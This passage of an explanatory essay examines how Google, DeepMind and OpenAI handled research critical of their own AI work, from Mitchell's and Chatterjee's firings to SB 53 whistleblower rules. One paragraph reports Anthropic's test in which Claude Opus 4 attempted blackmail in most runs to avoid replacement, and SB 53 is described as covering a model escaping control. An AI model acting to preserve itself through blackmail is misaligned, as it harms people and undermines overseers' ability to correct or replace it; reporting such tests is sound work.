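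In her public reply, Mitchell defended her reasons more than she disputed the copying. She wrote on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported her explanation that she had used software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Her account is compatible with Google's, since a script that gathers emails in bulk can easily pick up other people's private information. Neither side has published a list of the files, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the material was evidence of discrimination and how much was unrelated company business.

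Google therefore had a more ordinary reason for firing Mitchell than it had given for ending Gebru's employment. Many companies would dismiss a manager who sent thousands of internal files to outside accounts, whatever she thought of her colleague's treatment. Google may still have been stricter with a well-known critic than it would have been with someone else, but judging that would require knowing how it punished other employees who copied files on this scale. Mitchell's case was not about anything she had published, so it is weaker evidence of control over research than the edits to Carlini's paper.

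Mitchell's firing left the Ethical AI team without either of its leaders less than three months after Gebru's exit. Samy Bengio, their manager, later left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. Mitchell said Google had ordered her name removed from the disputed paper, and a version that appeared online in January listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author.

### What Google changed

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI, including the Ethical AI team. Croak was one of the company's few senior Black executives. She had served on an internal panel that reviewed new technology. When Gebru mentioned the language model paper in 2020, Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune.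 That change met part of the team's demands, but Croak reported to Dean, who had defended the order to withdraw the paper. In a video announcing her appointment, Croak said she wanted people in the field to discuss their disagreements "in a more diplomatic way".

On February 19, Google told staff that its inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. It would not say what the inquiry had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean wrote in a memo that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, but NDTV noted that he did not apologize directly to Gebru.

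He also announced several changes, described in a CNN report that Soga TV carried as *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits after controversy*. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and Google would more than double its employee retention staff. Progress on diversity would count in the performance evaluations of vice presidents and more senior executives. Google would also clarify how it handled the publication of sensitive research. Gebru replied that Google was adopting some of what she had presumably lost her job for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable for their actions".

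The evaluations addressed one of Gebru's complaints, that leaders faced no consequences for failing to hire women and people of color. The exit review might have slowed a dismissal like hers, which happened within about a day of her emails. But since Google did not say what had gone wrong, staff could not know what the reviewers were meant to prevent. In February 2025, Google told staff that it would no longer set diversity hiring goals, as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

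Google explained its plans for publication review at a staff meeting in February 2021, and Reuters heard a recording. Dean admitted the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google the previous September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told the meeting that Google needed to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting.

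Dean also tried to show which criticism he would accept, saying, for example, that he wanted studies of AI's environmental impact but objected to figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred". This was a sound objection to the 284-ton estimate in Gebru's paper. Rejecting inaccurate figures is also a sensible rule for reviewers, since it concerns whether a claim is true, but it would not have justified most of the edits Carlini described.

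### Whether the changes loosened control

The questionnaire was likely to make review lighter for most researchers. The old list was broad enough to catch harmless work on insurance or location data, and sorting projects by risk would spare many authors a round of meetings. But control over research on Google's own products probably tightened. Dean had promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities", and a Google source told Simonite this meant that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts. By Gebru's account, product leaders had objected to her paper, so the new arrangement gave a regular role to people with an interest in the result.

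More consultation can improve papers without censoring them. An engineer, for example, might have caught the 284-ton error before the paper was submitted. But the same engineer may also want to protect the product, so authors need a way to tell a correction from an attempt to soften their findings. Gebru had asked Google to name her reviewers and explain how they had reached their judgment. None of the reported changes gave authors a right to this information or to appeal to an independent person. In April 2021, some of the founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that company researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Google could have adopted this proposal and kept its power to refuse papers, but it would have had to defend its refusals.

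Google has not published figures on how many projects the questionnaire sent for extra vetting, or how many papers it changed or stopped afterward. The best available evidence of how the reforms worked comes indirectly from the papers that Reuters had written about. By July 2021, the recommender paper included the missing names, Carlini and his coauthors had called their finding worrying and named Gmail, and the Persian paper gave the rate at which people had corrected Google Translate. Google may have relaxed its rules by then, as it had promised. But these papers had already embarrassed the company, and most of their authors worked elsewhere, so managers had little to gain from fighting over them further. The papers are therefore a poor guide to how Google treated critical research that had received no press attention.

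## Publishing criticism of one's own AI company, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, thirteen months after firing Mitchell, Google fired another researcher, Satrajit Chatterjee, in a dispute over a paper. Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, had wanted to publish evidence against one of the company's most celebrated results, a program that designs parts of computer chips. His lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how a company handles such a paper, whereas the later reports about Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely mostly on anonymous staff.

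### The chip-design dispute at Google

A modern chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and engineers try to place them so that the wires stay short and signals arrive on time. In April 2020, Google researchers led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini announced a program that learned to do this by trial and error. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those that took human experts weeks. Jeff Dean was the paper's most senior author. Nature published a version in June 2021, and Google later named the method AlphaChip.

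Chatterjee's team had to find out whether Google could sell the method. In his sworn complaint, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), he alleges that the tests showed no clear advantage over existing tools. He says AlphaChip won on 13 of 20 designs, but its developers used eight variants of it to get those wins and ran the commercial tools on default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs failed to finish, and the developers counted these as losses. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes what was probably the same comparison as a blind study, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 designs to 4 and another by 15 to 1.

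Chatterjee put his concerns in a memo in November 2020, the month Kacholia ordered Gebru to withdraw her paper. Kacholia and Bengio both received it, but their roles were nearly the reverse of those in Gebru's case. By Chatterjee's account, Bengio accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs, while Kacholia endorsed another manager's view that he was a skeptic with rational worries. Chatterjee feared that Google's claims would mislead a chip-software company that was discussing a $120 million cloud deal with Google.

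He also alleges that Google submitted the chip paper to Nature that same month without publication review. If so, Dean criticized Gebru's group for skipping a two-week review just after a paper he co-authored had skipped review entirely. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but it is the most specific evidence yet for Le Roux's suspicion that managers chose when to enforce the rules.

"Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Design", a 2021 paper by Chatterjee and several colleagues, reported that an existing academic program achieved 26% better wire length than Google's method with 100,000 times less computation. Google set up a committee to consider the paper, whose chairman reported up to Dean. The committee refused publication in March 2022, and Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board. Google fired him that month. Engadget's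 *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings* gives a similar sequence, based on New York Times reporting. Google said it had fired him "with cause" and would not elaborate, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*.

Google's scientific answer is stronger than that statement. According to Goldie and colleagues, the committee found that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. Goldie's group had given the committee short scripts that got much better results from AlphaChip than Chatterjee's group had. Google has also used the method in several generations of its own AI chips, where a poor layout would cost it money. Nature opened an investigation in 2023, found little that needed correcting, and closed it the next year with an addendum.

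Outside tests have been less favorable. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that they had rebuilt the method and found no advantage over existing tools. Goldie and colleagues objected that the researchers had used too little computing power and had not trained the program on other chips first. The San Diego group later added this training in a revised paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), but a commercial tool still produced shorter wiring in the main comparisons. Google has not published results on public test designs, so outsiders cannot check the method at its best.

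Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the Nature paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. But Goldie and colleagues say he did not disclose that he had co-written the paper Google refused to publish, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

Google may therefore have been right that "Stronger Baselines" had flaws. But the committee's chairman worked under an author of the paper that "Stronger Baselines" criticized, and outside peer reviewers would have been better placed to judge the two papers. Chatterjee's firing is harder to assess, because Google had already warned him in 2021 for making "uncredible claims" of fraud against colleagues. Most companies would discipline a manager for groundless accusations. Google maintains that he admitted having no evidence, which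 he denies.

He sued under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Google argued that the case was only a disagreement between scientists. In July 2023 a judge tentatively let the claims proceed, reasoning that an internal dispute can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling, which is the last reported step in the case, did not establish that Google had retaliated, because a court takes the allegations as true at that stage.

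Chatterjee's lawyers state in a footnote that he does not allege that refusing to publish his paper was itself an unlawful act against him. His case depends on his having reported suspected fraud, so a researcher whose employer blocks an unwelcome but lawful finding would have no such claim.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory. Two years later, The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that seven current and former DeepMind scientists had told the Financial Times that the laboratory had made publishing harder. Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes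 a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

The remark is more about secrets than criticism. OpenAI had built its business on the Transformer, so Google had an ordinary commercial reason for the embargo. But former staff said DeepMind was also wary of studies that might expose flaws in Gemini, Google's main family of language models, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind tightens research release amid AI competition*.

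A current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it still published hundreds of papers a year. The person also said the new rules spared researchers from working on papers with no chance of approval.

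The Gemini paper is not public, and the claim comes from one anonymous source. If the employee is right about both papers, managers were avoiding public fights over any company's model, which is a broader aim than protecting Gemini but just as bad for readers. The embargo could also weaken criticism that managers eventually allow, because companies replace their models so often that after six months they can dismiss a reported flaw as belonging to an old version.

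### Departures from OpenAI's economics team

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the economic research team had left. Landymore's *Closed Book* attributes the account to four people who told WIRED that OpenAI had become "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy.

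CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. WIRED also reported an internal message in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should build solutions as well as publish research on them, because it was putting the technology into the world.

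All these articles retell WIRED's story, so they do not confirm it independently, and none identifies a study that OpenAI stopped. Cunningham is still a well-placed witness. He had co-written the company's research on how people use ChatGPT, and he moved to the independent evaluator METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company as a whole but a poor test for a paper, because an economist may find that AI is reducing young people's chances of employment long before anyone knows what to do about it. Dean made a similar demand in 2020 when he objected that Gebru's paper listed risks without explaining how to mitigate them.

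### What companies publish against themselves

AI companies do publish embarrassing results. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4, although no rule required it to. The company told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it emails revealing that the firm would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails indicated that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often it would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

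In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI on work from 44 occupations. Experts judged the output of a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of cases, compared with about 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish results showing that a competitor's model was ahead and that AI was approaching human professionals at some of their work.

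These examples show that companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. But a company can respond to such findings by training its next model to behave better or score higher, and Anthropic's result also supported its long-standing argument that advanced AI needs careful testing. Gebru and her coauthors had questioned whether companies should keep building larger models, and a company cannot answer that objection by releasing a new model.

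Such disclosures have also been uneven. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked it to publish such reports on a set timetable. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

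### Counting what never appeared

Published papers cannot show how much a company suppressed. Suppose one company completes 100 studies, 30 of them unfavorable, and blocks half of the unfavorable ones. A second company completes 85 studies, 15 of them unfavorable, and blocks none. Both publish 85 papers, 15 of them unfavorable, even though the first company blocked half of its unfavorable studies. Outsiders would also miss abandoned studies and softened findings like Carlini's.

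Ilan Strauss and three colleagues at the Social Science Research Council studied what AI companies publish in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on testing models and aligning them with their developers' intentions before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers also found large gaps in work on misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

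One would expect this pattern if companies discouraged research on their products' harms, but also if they had hired more people to work on alignment or if researchers had found newer problems more interesting. Strauss and his colleagues could not see rejected drafts, so their study shows which subjects companies neglect but doesn't establish the reason.

Medicine has a better method, because drug companies must register trials with regulators before the results are known. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 registered trials of antidepressants with the medical literature. American regulators had judged 36 of them negative or doubtful. Of those 36, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, the journals showed almost uniform success. AI companies already keep similar records in their publication review systems, and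 could release yearly counts of papers submitted, changed and refused without revealing secrets.

### Disclosing who vetted a paper

A 2021 proposal in the journal *AI and Ethics* called for company authors to disclose who vetted their work and how. Such disclosure would take little effort. With it, readers of the recommender paper that dropped its references to YouTube would have known that a Google manager had reviewed it. Journals could require this statement, as many already do for funding. Markov's omissions suggest that critics should face the same requirement.

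However, readers would see the statement only if the paper were published. It would not have helped Chatterjee, whose paper Google refused, and Google could still have ordered Gebru to withdraw hers. Disclosure would work much better alongside the yearly counts, since companies would then have to account for unpublished papers.

### Whistleblower protection and SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at companies that develop the most advanced models. A company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1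 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 would not have covered Gebru's complaint about the paper. The harms she described, such as biased training data and energy use, were serious but do not fit that definition. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which was not her team's job. It protects reports to officials and managers, so it would cover neither the conference paper nor her message to a mailing list. It also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, over 300 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

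The older law that Chatterjee used would have protected Gebru better, at least for her complaints to managers about discrimination, because discrimination is illegal. The difference between the laws still matters. In a 2026 lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI, a former engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety risks and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 53 might protect a warning about a catastrophic danger, but a warning about bias alone would need protection from another law.

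SB 53 promotes publication mainly through its reporting rules, which require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Publishing such summaries was previously voluntary. Companies can still decide what to publish about most of the subjects in Gebru's paper.

### Research outside the companies

Gebru left the industry and, in December 2021, a year after Google ended her employment, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a group of academics, activists and engineers who believe that technology should benefit everyone. In a June 2026 interview with Satyanarayana, published as *Timnit Gebru*, she called the field of AI "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers neglected basic practices such as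 documentation and keeping test questions out of training data. She wants funding for science to come from neither corporations nor the military.

She pointed to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for language revitalization and runs its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. She also argued that researchers cannot innovate by assuming unlimited data and chips. Large models' later results in mathematics count heavily against that claim, but they do not weaken her case for independent funding, because technical success is no reason to trust a company to report its own failures.

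DAIR's money would cover little of the cost of building such models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, about 27 times DAIR's starting budget. Critical research costs much less. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru needed only photographs and access to products already on sale. DAIR has also supported research in which data workers, who label text and images for AI companies, investigate their own working conditions.

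Lack of access is a harder problem than lack of money, because foundations cannot buy a company's internal information unless the company agrees to share it. Outsiders can question a chatbot but generally cannot inspect its training data, the company's unpublished tests, or records of how millions of people use it. The San Diego researchers, despite years of expertise in chip design, could not test AlphaChip on Google's own designs.

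Companies have begun to offer outside researchers some access, but on the companies' terms. In June 2026, OpenAI launched an Economic Research Exchange, in which selected outside researchers study AI's economic effects through structured projects (OpenAI, 2026). Outside economists' careers do not depend on OpenAI, so they may find it easier than Cunningham did to report bad news, but the company still has to select them. A stronger arrangement would let an independent body choose the projects and guarantee the researchers' right to publish, with the company checking drafts only for trade secrets and users' private data.
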